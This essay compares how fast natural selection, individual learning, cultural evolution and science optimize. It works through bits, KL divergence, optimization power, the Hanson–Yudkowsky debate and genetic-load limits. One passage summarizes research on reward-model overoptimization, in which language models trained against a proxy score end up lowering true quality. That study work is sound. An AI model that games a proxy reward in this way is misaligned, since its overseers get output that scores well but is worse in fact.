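# Comparing the speed of natural selection, learning, culture and science

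## What is being compared, and why a common scale was wanted

Natural selection, individual learning, cultural evolution and science all produce things that work better than chance alone would produce, but they seem to do so at very different speeds. Natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new organ. Instrument makers needed several centuries to develop the modern violin, while a mouse can learn a maze after ten rewards. All four are *optimization processes*, a general term for anything that reliably produces outcomes that rank high on some ordering. The ordering is reproductive success in the case of natural selection, and whatever the person wants in the case of someone solving a problem.

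Saying which process is fastest requires a measure of something they all produce per unit of time. There is no agreed measure, but candidates include bits of information, rates of change in bodies or tools, counts of inventions, and economic output.

### Four processes

Darwin's example of natural selection was the hinge of a bivalve shell, as Wasserman (2025) recounts in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*. Mutations alter the DNA that shapes the hinge, and animals whose hinges work better have more offspring, which inherit that DNA.

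The classic example of individual learning is Edward Thorndike's work with cats. Thorndike, an early psychologist of learning, shut each cat in a small box that it could escape by pressing a bar or sliding a latch, and gave it some fish when it got out. The cats tried different actions, and their escape times generally fell over repeated trials. Each cat's behaviour varies, the acts that brought release become more likely, and the result stays in one brain. Variation seems to affect the speed of learning. In *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance*, 14 mice took between 3 and 18 days to learn the best route through a maze, and those that explored more at the start took fewer days, though this is only a correlation in a small sample.

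The cultural example is the violin. Wasserman reports a study by Nia and colleagues of the sound holes in 470 instruments. Between the tenth and eighteenth centuries, the holes changed from plain circles to long f-shapes, and the instruments became louder. Nia and colleagues think that makers copied earlier instruments imperfectly, that some errors happened to raise the volume, and that makers then favoured the louder designs, which apprentices carried on.

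Science is harder to illustrate because it is a part of culture with unusual rules about what to keep. The theory of natural selection is one example. Darwin took the idea of selection from animal breeders, then saw how to apply it to nature when he read Malthus on population. Alfred Russel Wallace reached the same theory by another route. In this case, explanations vary, the ones that survive argument and evidence (ideally) last, and letters and books pass them on.

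Wasserman claims more broadly that blind trial and error, with little help from foresight, produced the violin and the theory as well as the hinge. That claim is disputed, but we can measure speed without settling it, because foresight, where it exists, is one of the things that can make a process fast.

### Bits, baselines and KL divergence

A bit is the amount of information that halves the number of remaining possibilities. Three bits pick out one possibility in 8, and ten bits one in 1,024. The maze at the top of this section comes from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which reports that mice made correct ten-bit choices after only ten rewards. A mouse choosing at random among 1,024 equally likely alternatives would be right about once in a thousand tries.

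The number of bits depends on what "at random" is assumed to mean. This baseline is the distribution of outcomes expected without the process. Suppose natural selection has fixed a particular letter at one position in a stretch of DNA. If all four letters would be equally common there without selection, selection has supplied two bits. If mutation alone would have put that same letter there half the time, selection has supplied only one bit, even though the resulting DNA is the same.

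Processes rarely fix an outcome completely. More often they shift the odds, and for that one needs the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence), which measures in bits how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D = \sum_u \psi(u)\,\log_2\frac{\psi(u)}{\varphi(u)}$$

Here $\varphi(u)$ is the probability of outcome $u$ under the baseline, and $\psi(u)$ is its probability with the process at work. If a gene has two variants that would be equally likely without selection, and selection raises the probability of the better one to 90%, then D = 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.76 − 0.23, or about 0.53 bits. If selection raised it only to 75%, D would be 0.19 bits, and at 100% it would be exactly one bit.

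Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, define genetic information as this quantity, the KL divergence between what evolves with selection and what would evolve without it. A single bit can therefore be spread across several genes. For example, about five independent genes, each pushed from 50% to 75%, together hold about one bit, although each gene alone shows only a mild bias.

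Claude Shannon published his mathematical theory of communication in 1948. According to the history in *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*, the geneticist Motoo Kimura was among the first to treat natural selection as a process that gains information about the environment.

### The dispute of 2008

The wish for a common scale became pressing in an argument about artificial intelligence. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, disagreed in a long series of blog posts about whether a generally intelligent machine could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Both men used the past as evidence, but they measured different things in it.

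In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson described long eras of steady growth separated by a few rare innovations, such as those behind farming and industry, that changed the growth rate.

Yudkowsky (2008) replied in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* that this was the wrong graph to draw. He described the history of life as a series of optimizers. Before life there was no cumulative search, because a star that burned longer or brighter did not change the odds for the next star. Then molecules began to copy themselves with errors, so successful patterns led to trials of similar patterns. Animal brains could learn, but what a cat learns is lost when it dies and so adds little to the world. Only human brains, with language and writing, began to accumulate designs as natural selection does.

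Yudkowsky distinguished the object level (the things a process optimizes, such as cats and butterflies) from the meta level (the structure of the process itself). He held that for most of history the meta level stayed the same while the products accumulated at an accelerating rate, because each innovation made others possible. Occasionally the optimizer itself changed, as when sex altered natural selection and science altered human thought, and each time a faster epoch began. He argued that a machine able to redesign its own intelligence would break this pattern, since no part of the optimizer would stay fixed.

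The essay gives only rough numbers for speed. Natural selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. The comparison is loose because the millions of years cover most of the work, while the afternoon covers only the last step. The programmer starts from languages, tools and training that other people took decades to build. In a later post, Yudkowsky imagined two observers, before human history, guessing how fast brains would turn out to be. The sceptic guesses a 50% advantage over natural selection, and the believer guesses a thousandfold advantage. The dialogue is a joke about failures of imagination, but it also shows the difficulty of comparing speeds, since the two guesses differ by a factor of several hundred and the observers have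 not agreed on what to count.

Hanson answered the same day. In Hanson's *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism* (2008) the preferred quantity is realized capability, meaning population and resource use, whatever innovations lay behind it. He read Yudkowsky as ranking innovations by their effect on growth:

1. a new dominant process, such as natural selection or human culture;
2. improvements to the workings of such a process, such as cells, sex, writing and science;
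3. ordinary innovations that open the way for others.

He complained that Yudkowsky had given no theoretical argument for this order, then tested it against the fossil record. His list of the most dramatic events in that record has the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), filamentous bacteria-like organisms (3.5 billion), single-celled organisms with complex cells (1.8 billion), sexual organisms (1.1 billion) and multicellular animals (0.6 billion). Perhaps two of the five belong in the middle rank and none in the top one, and human culture barely shows up beside them.

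This half of the test is weak, as Hanson partly admitted. The start of natural selection left no fossils, so it could hardly have been on the list, and prominence in the fossil record does not measure growth rate. Some readers also objected that humans are conspicuous in the record, since the large mammals of North America disappeared at about the time people arrived.

Hanson's economic evidence was better. He estimated that the last three big transitions, the arrival of humans, farming and industry, had effects of similar size on growth rates, whereas Yudkowsky's ranking implies that the arrival of humans had by far the largest effect. The ranking also didn't fit the causes of farming and industry. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for crops. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting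 an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large, dense economy could support.

### What Yudkowsky meant by speed

Yudkowsky had not intended any such prediction. In his November 2008 post "Observing Optimization", he said that he wanted to measure the speed at which information accumulates, which he called "optimization velocity", and that population was a poor guide to it. For example, a new kind of wolf that burns 10% more energy a day but is 20% better at hunting can displace the old kind. If the supply of prey is fixed, the land then supports fewer wolves, so Hanson's measure falls even though natural selection has produced a better hunter. Yudkowsky said that for natural selection he would instead look at how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change.

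An earlier thought experiment of his makes the same point on a larger scale. He imagines replacing several tons of the first primitive replicators on the young Earth with a few dozen modern cells. The mass of living things would shrink drastically, but evolution would have jumped ahead by billions of years.

Yudkowsky's *Life's Story Continues* (2008) splits optimization velocity into three parts. The *slope* of the search space is how many better designs lie close to the present one, and how much better they are. *Resources* are whatever carries out the search, such as the animals in a population or the computing power available to a program. *Efficiency* is how much search a given amount of resources yields, and it depends on the structure of the optimizer.

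In this scheme, cells mostly improved the slope, because they allowed division of labour and kept the benefits of useful chemistry inside one boundary. Sex changed the structure of the optimizer. Farming increased resources by supporting perhaps a hundred times as many people, even if worse nutrition made each of them think slightly less well.

The three parts do not simply multiply. Yudkowsky guessed that when a population is too small for every mutation to appear in each generation, the speed of evolution would rise only with the logarithm of population size. A population of a million animals would then evolve only twice as fast as a population of a thousand. He said he had not done the mathematics.

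Yudkowsky also used the scheme to answer Hanson's charge of "meta-level determinism", denying that only changes to the optimizer matter. Such changes are rare, so most of the historical record reflects the slope, and an ordinary innovation can have an enormous effect if it opens up a rich region of new designs. Growth can also accelerate with no change to the optimizer if a larger stock of knowledge or genes offers more ways to improve. Hanson agreed that an innovation's effect depends on far more than whether it is "meta", and allowed that meta innovations may well be bigger on average.

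That narrowed the disagreement and made it harder to test. Slope, resources and efficiency have no units in these posts, and one can explain almost any past acceleration by choosing among them after the fact. Yudkowsky himself called it a matter of taste whether cells counted as a change to the optimizer, and by the time he got to DNA he said his abstractions were "already breaking down". It was fair of Hanson to complain that the ideas needed some connection to data, and of Yudkowsky to complain that a growth curve does not show what caused the growth.

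### What a measure of speed must fix

A better comparison requires stating what quantity is measured, the baseline, how time is measured, and whether the measurement concerns an individual or a population.

The wolves example shows why the choice of quantity matters. Complexity is hard to use in place of population. Yudkowsky cited the biologist George Williams, who pointed out that the "simple" liver fluke passes through a series of body forms, in water, in snails, on grass and in sheep. Whether it is more advanced than a mammal depends on which stages one counts.

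Violins show the need for a baseline. Changes to the sound holes made the instrument louder, but the outline of the body changed too, and Chitwood concluded in *Imitation, Genetic Lineages, and Time Influenced the Morphological Evolution of the Violin* that this variation does not affect the sound. Makers imitated one another, and small peculiarities spread. A measure that counted all change in shape as improvement would wrongly include a good deal of drift.

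The unit used to count time can change a result by orders of magnitude. In a study by Rosenberg and colleagues, mice learned to make a ten-bit choice in ten rewards, which could be counted as one bit per reward. The mice also made about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour, so if the ten rewards took an hour, they learned 0.005 bits per decision. Measuring natural selection per generation has the same problem, since a generation lasts less than an hour for some bacteria and decades for people.

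Hledík and colleagues find that, in natural selection, the state of a whole population contains at least as much information as a genotype drawn from it, and can contain much more when mutation is strong. The gap between individual and population is wider in learning. One of Thorndike's cats could improve a great deal over a run of trials, but the next cat started from scratch, and a century of such experiments would not have made cats as a species any better at opening boxes.

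## Bits of optimization: how improbable the result is

Yudkowsky already had a quantity in mind when he wrote about optimization velocity. A month earlier, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he had proposed to measure a process by how unlikely its results would be without it. The calculation has three steps:

1. Rank all the possible outcomes from worst to best, by the process's own ordering.
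2. Find the probability, under the baseline, of an outcome at least as good as the one the process reached.
3. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability.

In symbols, the optimization power of an outcome $x$ is

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is the baseline probability of outcome $y$, and the sum runs over every outcome that ranks level with $x$ or above it. If eight outcomes are equally likely and the process reaches the second best, two of the eight qualify, the probability is 1/4, and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, and a one-in-a-million result scores about 20.

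Step 2 sums the probabilities of all outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred. If it used only the probability of the exact outcome, a sorted pack of cards and a jumbled one would get the same score, because every order of a shuffled pack is equally improbable, at about 226 bits. With the sum, only orders near the top of the ranking score highly.

Yudkowsky added that a high score is evidence that an optimizer was at work. But one reader pointed out that if every optimizer one might expect to meet delivers at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries.

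Nobody can compute the score exactly outside small, formal problems, as Yudkowsky accepted. His example in *Optimization* (2008), an earlier statement of the idea, was a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms make a vehicle, but nobody knows the actual share. He saw the definition as a standard that cruder measures could approximate.

### The same formula in molecular biology

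Molecules offer better prospects, because chemists can make random ones in enormous numbers and test them. Jack Szostak, a biologist, introduced a measure called *functional information* in 2003. Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, define it as

$$I(E) = -\log_2 F(E)$$

where $E$ is how well something performs a chosen function, and $F(E)$ is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform it at least that well. This is Yudkowsky's formula with "works at least as well" in place of "ranks at least as high". It makes no mention of a mind or a preference.

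Their first example is a ten-letter message that will bring the fire brigade to a house on the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. FIREONMAIN would do, and so would some misspellings. They guess that about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible strings would work, which is about 37 bits (the chapter prints 36).

The improbability of a selected result has been measured for aptamers, strands of RNA that fold into a shape that binds a particular molecule. To find them, researchers start with as many as 10¹⁶ random strands, keep the ones that stick to the target, copy those with mutations, and repeat. *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures* (Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues, 2004) compared eleven aptamers that bind GTP, one of the building blocks of RNA, and measured how much information it took to specify each structure. Aptamers that bound ten times as tightly took about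 10 more bits to specify. That is equivalent to fixing five more letters of the sequence, at two bits a letter, and it makes the structure about 1,000 times rarer among random strands.

Eleven molecules are a small sample, and the paired stretches of a folded strand are hard to count. Carothers and colleagues counted them using three methods. *RNACompress*, a later study that measured complexity using data compression, found the same correlation between complexity and binding.

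The relationship between bits and performance can be much less regular. Hazen and colleagues also generated ten million random programs in Avida, a simulation in which small computer programs copy themselves and evolve. About one random program in 1,000 could do any logic or arithmetic, which corresponds to about 10 bits. They then counted how many times each program carried out one particular logical operation. The fraction of programs that reached a given count mostly fell smoothly as the count rose, but it dropped abruptly between 48 and 49 and again between 58 and 59, so the number of bits required jumped at those points. They attribute the drops to separate families of solutions, each with its own maximum count.

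The sample size also limits how many bits this method can measure. Ten million random programs will rarely include anything much rarer than one in ten million, which is only about 23 bits.

### Two scores for one search

It helps to have a process simple enough to score exactly. Suppose that someone draws 1,024 samples from the baseline and keeps the best.

For any draw, let $u$ be the share of the baseline that is at least as good. If there are no ties, a single random draw is equally likely to have any $u$ between 0 and 1. The best of $N$ draws is the one with the smallest $u$, and the probability density of that smallest value is $N(1-u)^{N-1}$, since one draw must land at $u$ and the other $N-1$ must do worse. Its average optimization power is therefore

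$$\int_0^1 -\log_2(u)\; N(1-u)^{N-1}\,du = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1N\right)$$

For 1,024 draws the sum in brackets is 7.51, and the score is 10.8 bits.

KL divergence asks how far the whole distribution of results has moved from the baseline. Under the baseline the density of $u$ is 1 everywhere, so

$$D = \int_0^1 N(1-u)^{N-1}\log_2\!\left[N(1-u)^{N-1}\right]du = \log_2 N - \frac{N-1}{N\ln 2}$$

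which for 1,024 draws is 10 − 1.44, or about 8.6 bits. (Where ties are possible this is an upper limit, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives in natural logarithms as log N − (N−1)/N.)

Picking the best of 1,024 draws gives a KL divergence of less than 10 bits, even though 1,024 is 2¹⁰, because the best draw falls outside the top 1/1,024 of the baseline about 37% of the time. A process that always landed in that slice, with no preference within it, would have a KL divergence of exactly 10 bits.

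The two scores also have different zero points. A single random draw, with no selection, has a KL divergence of zero but an average optimization power of 1.44 bits, because some random draws happen to be good. KL divergence also doesn't distinguish selection for better results from selection for worse ones. Keeping the *worst* of the 1,024 draws would again give a KL divergence of 8.6 bits, but an optimization power of only about 0.001 bits.

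"Bits" can measure different quantities. The genetic information that Hledík and colleagues define for natural selection is a KL divergence, while the functional information of an RNA strand is a measure of improbability. Figures from the two literatures therefore can't be compared directly.

### From power to speed

If speed is measured as bits divided by time taken, a random searcher's speed depends almost entirely on how hard its target is, because each extra bit doubles the average number of draws needed. A target that takes up 1/2ᵇ of the baseline takes 2ᵇ draws on average to hit, so 8 bits take 256 draws, 9 bits take 512 and 10 bits take 1,024. At a thousand draws a second, the searcher would need about a second for 10 bits, 17 minutes for 20 bits, 12 days for 30 and 35 years for 40.

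Other searchers avoid the doubling. If a lock with ten switches clicks whenever a switch is in the right position, the tenth switch takes no longer to solve than the ninth. If the person at the lock works out that the switches must alternate up and down, adding more switches doesn't make the lock harder to solve, though it takes longer to move them all.

A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), one of Yudkowsky's posts from the same month, took this case to an extreme by comparing two tasks. The first is to print ten million identical binary digits. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can do it. The second is to print ten million digits that form a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Millions of times as many strings qualify, so the score is lower, but the task is far harder. Yudkowsky replied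 that the first task seems easy only because a human mind finds the short program without noticing any effort. A searcher that could only submit whole strings and be told whether each one qualified would find the identical digits harder to hit than a song. He is right, but this means that the score measures difficulty only for a random searcher.

Natural selection also does better than random search. Yudkowsky estimated that it could have run about 10⁴⁴ experiments over 3.85 billion years. If those had been independent random draws, the best would have scored roughly 146 bits, enough to specify about 73 letters of DNA. Genomes contain far more working sequence than that because each generation starts from the survivors of the last. The gain per generation is also limited.

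Time is only one of the resources that optimization uses. Readers of both posts complained that if resources don't count, the best method for many problems is to try every possibility. Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) drew the same complaint, and he answered that resources affect the score indirectly, because a machine that can run for only one year and relies on exhaustive search will usually achieve nothing and so score nothing. This works for scoring a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, but not for scoring a method by itself.

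In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. He called natural selection stupid by this measure compared with human engineers, who use vastly less time and material. Hanson objected that dividing by resources made little sense. He wanted a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on each input and to calculate how much a little more of any input would add.

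Yudkowsky admitted that dividing bits of optimization by computing steps was "handwaving", and his own example shows why Hanson was right about it. If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion steps and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, both score 40 bits per trillion steps. But for a random searcher, an 80-bit target is about a trillion times as hard to hit as a 40-bit one, so the second mind is probably much better designed.

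He raised fair questions about production functions in return. Economists can add up unlike inputs because markets put prices on them, but those prices depend on someone valuing the inputs, and no market does this for natural selection. Informational outputs don't add up like tons of steel either, since two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. He settled for a partial ordering, in which one process is better than another if it achieves more with the same resources. That seems the soundest version, although it can't rank some pairs, such as when one process achieves more with a little computing power and the other achieves more with a lot.

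Measured speed also depends on what counts as one piece of work. Independent scores add, so if each game won by Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, was worth 5 bits, a hundred wins would be worth 500. Deep Blue had to search afresh in every game, but its programmers, as Yudkowsky noted, did their work once for the whole series. Those 500 bits would count as fast work if we timed the machine's searches, but as slow work if we timed the engineering.

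### The baseline, the ordering and the searcher

A program told to print the smallest number it can will print 0. If its display has three digits, 0 is one of 1,000 possible outputs and scores about 10 bits. With six digits, the same program scores about 20 bits because there are 1,000,000 possible outputs.

One remedy is to weight each outcome by how likely it would have been without optimization. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that reviews several proposed definitions of optimization, tested this with the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If all possible worlds count equally, both tacos get the same score. Realistic probabilities correctly give the desert taco a higher score, but someone has to specify how improbable it is, and the reader thought this was nearly the whole problem. This is easier for natural selection,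 because geneticists can model what mutation and chance would do without it, while nobody has a comparable model of what instrument makers would have built if they hadn't cared about sound.

The ordering can also be chosen to fit the result. After 30 coin flips, anyone can claim to have wanted exactly the sequence that came up, and so to have achieved 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky's answer was that stating a process's goal and how powerful it is should shorten the description of what happens. Specifying one particular sequence as the goal takes 30 bits, so it saves nothing. Sometimes there is no ordering at all. One gene variant may displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first, and he declined to call that cycle optimization.

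Even with the baseline and ordering fixed, solving problems of very different difficulty can earn the same number of bits. A reader of Armstrong's post compared two problems. The first is to find the number that must be added to *x* to make *z*, which is subtraction. The second is to find settings of true and false that satisfy a long logical formula, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. If both are set up so that a random guess succeeds equally often, a pocket calculator that solves the first earns as many bits as a machine that could solve the second. Yudkowsky accepted that the structure of a problem depends on who is searching. Natural selection can try only sequences close to those it already has, while a human engineer sees quite different designs as neighbours.

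Water running downhill also scores bits. If a valley is divided into 1,024 squares of equal area, ranked by height, rain that collects in the lowest square scores 10 bits, perhaps within an hour. Hazen and colleagues propose something similar for sand, which wind or water shapes into ripples that dissipate energy. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023) extends "function" to cover mere stability. That is reasonable for measuring how special an arrangement is but awkward for measuring speed, because a mountain stream would rank as faster than natural selection.

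The stream's bits disappear if the baseline includes gravity, because water is then expected to end up at the bottom of a valley. Yudkowsky also proposed speaking of optimization only when no simpler description will do. If a coin always lands heads, we can say that without adding that the coin wants to. He granted that this test depends on the observer, since a powerful enough mind could predict a human brain as one predicts a machine, without mentioning goals. But he did not think the score itself should depend on effort. Programmers had recently written a program that provably played checkers without error, and he argued that if a mechanical solution meant no optimization, checkers would now require none.

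### Attempts at repair

Armstrong's main objection was that optimization power measures how hard a result is to find, not how good it is. A solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human one but only very slightly better. One reader thought this a virtue, since it would show that little improvement is available in that direction. It is a drawback when comparing speeds, because a process could gain bits quickly while hardly improving anything.

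*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include the size of an improvement by using a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Adding a constant to all of these numbers, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the preferences they describe, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature. A sound measure of optimization should therefore not depend on which scale is used.

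The post's first fix sets the utility of the worst outcome to zero. The score is then minus the logarithm of the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Rescaling the utilities no longer changes the score. The stated drawback is that an imaginary, impossible outcome with a hugely negative utility can make the score arbitrarily low.

The post's repair was meant to give more credit to a second-best outcome that is nearly as good as the best, but it fails to do so even in a simple case. If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 9 and 10, the best supplies 10/19 of the total and scores 0.93 bits. The second best scores 0 bits because it and the best together supply the whole total, and it would score the same if it were worth 1 instead of 9. Adding an impossible outcome worth minus a million raises the scores to 1.58 and 0.58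 bits, the same as under Yudkowsky's original definition. The impossible outcome does distort the measure, as the post warns, but it does so by removing the information about utility that the repair was meant to add.

The second proposal comes from John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents. He turns a utility function into a probability distribution in which each extra unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability:

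$$q(x) = \frac{2^{u(x)}}{\sum_y 2^{u(y)}}$$

Taking logarithms gives $-\log_2 q(x) = -u(x) + \text{constant}$. Maximizing expected utility is therefore the same as minimizing the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome in a code built for $q$. This equivalence is exact and does not require a worst outcome. But it makes a bit the same as a unit of utility, so the number of bits depends on the scale chosen for utility. If two outcomes have utilities 9 and 10, the better one takes one bit fewer to describe, whereas if the same preferences are written as 90 and 100, it takes ten fewer. Wentworth's version thus loses the fixed unit, which was the main attraction of bits.

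Yudkowsky's definition at least has a unit, which comes from the baseline. An ordering without probabilities would be even worse for measuring speed. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that one can't add up ranks along a path, only pick out a state, such as the worst or the middle one. According to *Defining optimization*, a research group's account of the problem, there is still no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system.

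### Equal divergence and unequal improvement

Calculating KL divergence requires only two distributions, not an ordering or a utility function. Researchers who train language models use it to measure how far training has moved a model from where it started, which made it possible to test whether equal numbers of bits bring equal improvement.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) compares two methods of getting high-scoring answers from a model. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, as in the example of 1,024 draws. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In both cases, the score came from a proxy model that predicts how good an answer is, and a separate "gold" model stood in for true quality.

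The gold score followed a different curve for each method as KL divergence increased. Reinforcement learning used more divergence to reach a given improvement, and also more before *overoptimization* set in, the point at which pushing the proxy higher makes true quality fall. The relation between proxy score and gold score was similar for both methods, which suggests that they differed mainly in how much divergence they used to raise the proxy score. A model can move far from its baseline in ways unrelated to quality, and KL divergence includes those changes.

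For reinforcement learning the curve was

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D}$$

where $R$ is the gold score, $D$ is the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The square root has a simple source in an idealized case. If scores under the baseline form a bell curve, and optimization slides the whole curve up by $s$ standard deviations, the KL divergence is 0.72$s^2$ bits. Twice the improvement then costs four times the bits, even before any overoptimization.

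Later work has mostly supported this picture. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate proxy model, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic function of the KL divergence. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* cites evidence that best-of-n often beats reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence.

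*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also accounts for the amount of training data. It finds that performance grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the data. Doubling the useful divergence would therefore require squaring the number of comparisons. The same law fits both best-of-n and *policy tilting*, which raises the probability of each answer according to its score. This is consistent with the gap Gao and colleagues found, because tilting in its standard exponential form reaches a given average proxy score with the least possible KL divergence, while ordinary reinforcement learning has no such guarantee.

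## How many bits natural selection gains in a generation

A population can lose only so many of its young each generation and still replace itself. Natural selection works through those losses, so this cap also limits how fast it can act. From the late 1950s, geneticists tried to express the limit in bits, and their answers range from a fraction of a bit to thousands of bits per generation.

### The cost of replacing one gene variant

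The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane took the first step in 1957 by counting *selective deaths*, the extra deaths that occur because individuals lack a beneficial gene variant. *Substitution load revisited* explains that these include potential offspring that never exist, because lower fertility is mathematically equivalent to higher mortality.

The simplest case is a haploid organism, which has one copy of each gene. Suppose that a share $p$ of the population carries a beneficial variant. For every carrier that survives to breed, only $1-s$ non-carriers do, so $s$ is the strength of selection. Since a share $1-p$ of the population lacks the variant, selective deaths in each generation come to $s(1-p)$ of the population. Meanwhile the variant spreads at the rate

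$$\frac{dp}{dt} = s\,p\,(1-p)$$

with time measured in generations. The total cost of taking the variant from a starting share $p_0$ to the whole population is then

$$\int s(1-p)\,dt = \int_{p_0}^{1} \frac{s(1-p)}{s\,p(1-p)}\,dp = \int_{p_0}^{1}\frac{dp}{p} = -\ln p_0$$

The $s$ cancels, so the total number of deaths does not depend on the strength of selection. Stronger selection causes more deaths per generation, but for fewer generations.

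If the variant starts in one individual in 1,024, the selective deaths needed to spread it to everyone total ln 1,024, or 6.9, times the population size. A population that stays at a million therefore needs about 6.9 million selective deaths, spread over many generations. The chance that a randomly picked individual carries the variant rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty, a gain of 10 bits. Each bit therefore requires selective deaths equal to 69% of the population (ln 2 = 0.69), whatever the starting share. Haldane used a starting share of 1 in 10,000, which requires selective deaths equal to 9.2 times the population and gains 13.3 bits. The formula is an approximation for fairly weak selection, and he suggested keeping $s$ below one third.

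The speed of selection depends on $s$, although its cost does not. Carriers take about 13.9/$s$ generations to go from 1 in 1,024 of the population to 1,023 in 1,024. With a 1% disadvantage for non-carriers, that is nearly 1,400 generations, or 0.007 bits per generation. With a 10% disadvantage, it is 139 generations, or 0.07 bits per generation.

Motoo Kimura noticed that Haldane's cost equals the information gained by fixing the variant, apart from the choice of unit. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (de Vladar and Barton, 2011) says that this relation applies very generally to asexual populations but fails when organisms mix their genes by recombination.

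### Kimura's total since the Cambrian

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined genetic information as minus the logarithm of the probability that a genetic constitution would arise by chance. This is a measure of improbability, like optimization power. He showed that it accumulates in proportion to the *substitutional load*, the loss of fitness that a population bears while better variants replace worse ones:

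$$H = \frac{L_e}{\ln 2}$$

where $H$ is in bits per generation and $L_e$ is the load.

He estimated the load using the method of Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, which needed three assumptions. He took a rate of one gene substitution every 300 generations from Haldane, and a figure for the damage done by harmful mutations from data on marriages between relatives. The third assumption was his own hypothesis that evolution adjusts the mutation rate and the dominance of harmful genes to minimize the total load. The estimated load was 0.199, which means 0.29 bits per generation.

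Over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, when many of the main animal groups appear in the fossil record, natural selection's total gain is of the order of 10⁸ bits. Assuming one generation a year, it is 1.4 × 10⁸ bits, or about 18 megabytes. Kimura took this total as the amount by which higher animals are better organized than their Cambrian ancestors.

His hypothesis had some support, since it predicted a mutation rate and a degree of dominance close to those observed in fruit flies. But the estimate of 0.29 bits per generation is uncertain. At one substitution every 300 generations, it implies 86 bits per substitution, while Haldane's starting share gives only 13 bits in the haploid case. The cost of selection varies with dominance and the number of gene copies, which may explain the gap. At 13 bits per substitution, however, the total since the Cambrian would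 be about 2 × 10⁷ bits.

The number of bits also depends on the baseline. Those 13 bits measure how rare the variant was in the population when selection began. If the variant differs from its predecessor by one DNA letter, the same replacement counts as at most two bits when measured against random DNA.

### One bit or thousands

Robert Worden proposed the next limit in 1995 and restated it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022). If each mating pair has $N$ offspring on average, a species gains less than about log₂($N$/2) bits per generation over the long term. With four offspring per pair, of which two survive, the limit is one bit, and with sixteen it is three. This gain is shared among all the species' traits, including the brain, the immune system and the limbs. Harmful mutations and the wait for useful ones reduce it further.

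Worden counts what he calls *genetic information in the phenotype* (an organism's observable traits). If half of one species has blue eyes and half brown, and all members of another have blue eyes, the second species has one bit more. Halving the variation in body weight, from 10 kg around the average to 5 kg, also adds one bit. He grants that a species can exceed the limit for a while. For example, a descendant of moles might recover working eyes within a few generations if the instructions for them had survived unused in its DNA.

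This measure can give odd results because it depends on how widely a trait varies. A species that doubled its average weight while keeping the same spread of weights would gain no information. A small island population that became all blue-eyed by chance would gain a bit of information without any selection.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, as Worden describes it, a genome is a string of $G$ positions, each either good (1) or bad (0), and an individual's fitness is the number of good positions. In each generation the population doubles, then the less fit half dies. MacKay found that mutation alone gains up to about one bit per generation, while recombination allows a gain of the order of √$G$ bits.

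The square root arises because the number of good positions per genome in a random population has a standard deviation of √$G$/2, around an average of $G$/2. Removing the lower half of a bell curve raises its average by 0.8 standard deviations, so one generation adds about 0.4√$G$ good positions. For a genome of 100 million positions, that is about 4,000.

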